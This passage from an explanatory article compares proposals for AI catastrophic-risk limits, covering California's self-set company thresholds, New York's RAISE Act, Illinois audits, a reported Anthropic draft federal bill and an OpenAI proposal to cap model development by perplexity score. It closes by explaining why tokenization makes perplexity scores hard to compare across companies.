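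The law specifies how much harm counts as a catastrophe but not how likely one may become before a company has to act. It refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and each company decides what that means for its thresholds. A company can therefore set a lax limit and still comply with its own framework.

The one way officials can challenge the estimate itself is through the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Heron's developer could be breaking the law if it said that the model added 0.4 percentage points of risk when its own specialists had settled on 4. If the specialists had honestly reached 0.4 by a poor method, the state would find it much harder to object.

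*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the science is young. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design and disclose their own practices, and the state checks their claims. The report warns that California still needs stronger evaluation capacity and must decide how detailed a framework has to be.

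The pool of reviewers is small, and developers want to hire the people who know enough to challenge their estimates. After working on the report, for example, one of its writers moved to Anthropic, another moved to the California office that receives the companies' reports, and one of its advisers moved to OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. It allows only 72 hours for reporting a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee large developers, but each developer still writes its own thresholds, as in California.

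Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires audits from 2028. An auditor who only compares a company's actions with its framework can find that the company skipped a test or missed a deadline, but not that its risk limit was too high. The audits would be a much stronger check if auditors could also ask a second group of experts to estimate the same risk without seeing the company's estimate.

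### Anthropic's draft bill

A federal law could set the limit instead of leaving it to the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic was privately promoting a bill that would let the US government block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's reporting, adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

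Independent evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would assess the developers and their models. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Unlike the voluntary reviews, the bill would give an outsider's estimate legal force. The evaluators would apply a limit the company had not written, and a judge would settle any dispute. The bill's limit of 50 people is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

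Like the California law, however, the bill sets no probability. Without safeguards, Heron would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion grid attack by two percentage points. The damage would be ten times the bill's limit, but Heron's developer could argue that one extra attack every 50 years on average is not "imminent". The evaluators, the department and the judge would each have to decide how likely and how soon an attack must be to count as "imminent".

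Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing bill in the House of Representatives. The proposal would override some state laws, including California's, and forbid any other federal body from suspending a model. A developer might therefore face a clearer limit, with fewer officials able to enforce it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out broader principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He would let a qualified government agency set capability thresholds and block the training or release of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no values for these thresholds. He also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, which is hard to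 reconcile with the reported terms of the October bill.

An agency with that power could challenge both the threshold and the estimate. Some critics still thought the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. He objects to thresholds that a company may pass once its safeguards improve.

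### A shared limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different way to take the measurement out of expert hands. On 22 November 2026, he suggested that developers agree not to build models beyond certain limits until they are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. For *N* tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

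log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

Lower scores mean better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training. The last column of the table converts each score to the model's typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

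| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A reviewer with the model and the test data could check such a score, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model's help is "meaningful". However, small changes in the score can accompany large changes in what a model can do, and experts have no good record of predicting which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki does not know what abilities to expect between scores of 0.68 and 0.70. Choosing a limit would therefore still require judging the danger of a model before anyone had seen it.

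Much progress also doesn't show up in the score. In Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that it does not reflect a model's step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases its abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between.

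Comparing companies' models is also difficult because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total score of 760. If one company's system splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.76. If the other's splits it into 1,200, its model's log-perplexity is 0.63, and that model appears far more advanced. Microsoft's figure is comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same system and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the file instead, which would be the same for everyone.

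Companies could probably solve those technical problems if they agreed to share test data. The rest of the proposal is less developed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. As an example of progress that would allow developers to go further, he gave a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify how to measure that progress or who would verify it. Somebody would have to judge whether the new tools worked well enough to lift the limit. If each company judged its own tools, rivals would have no say in that decision, even if they could verify the perplexity score.
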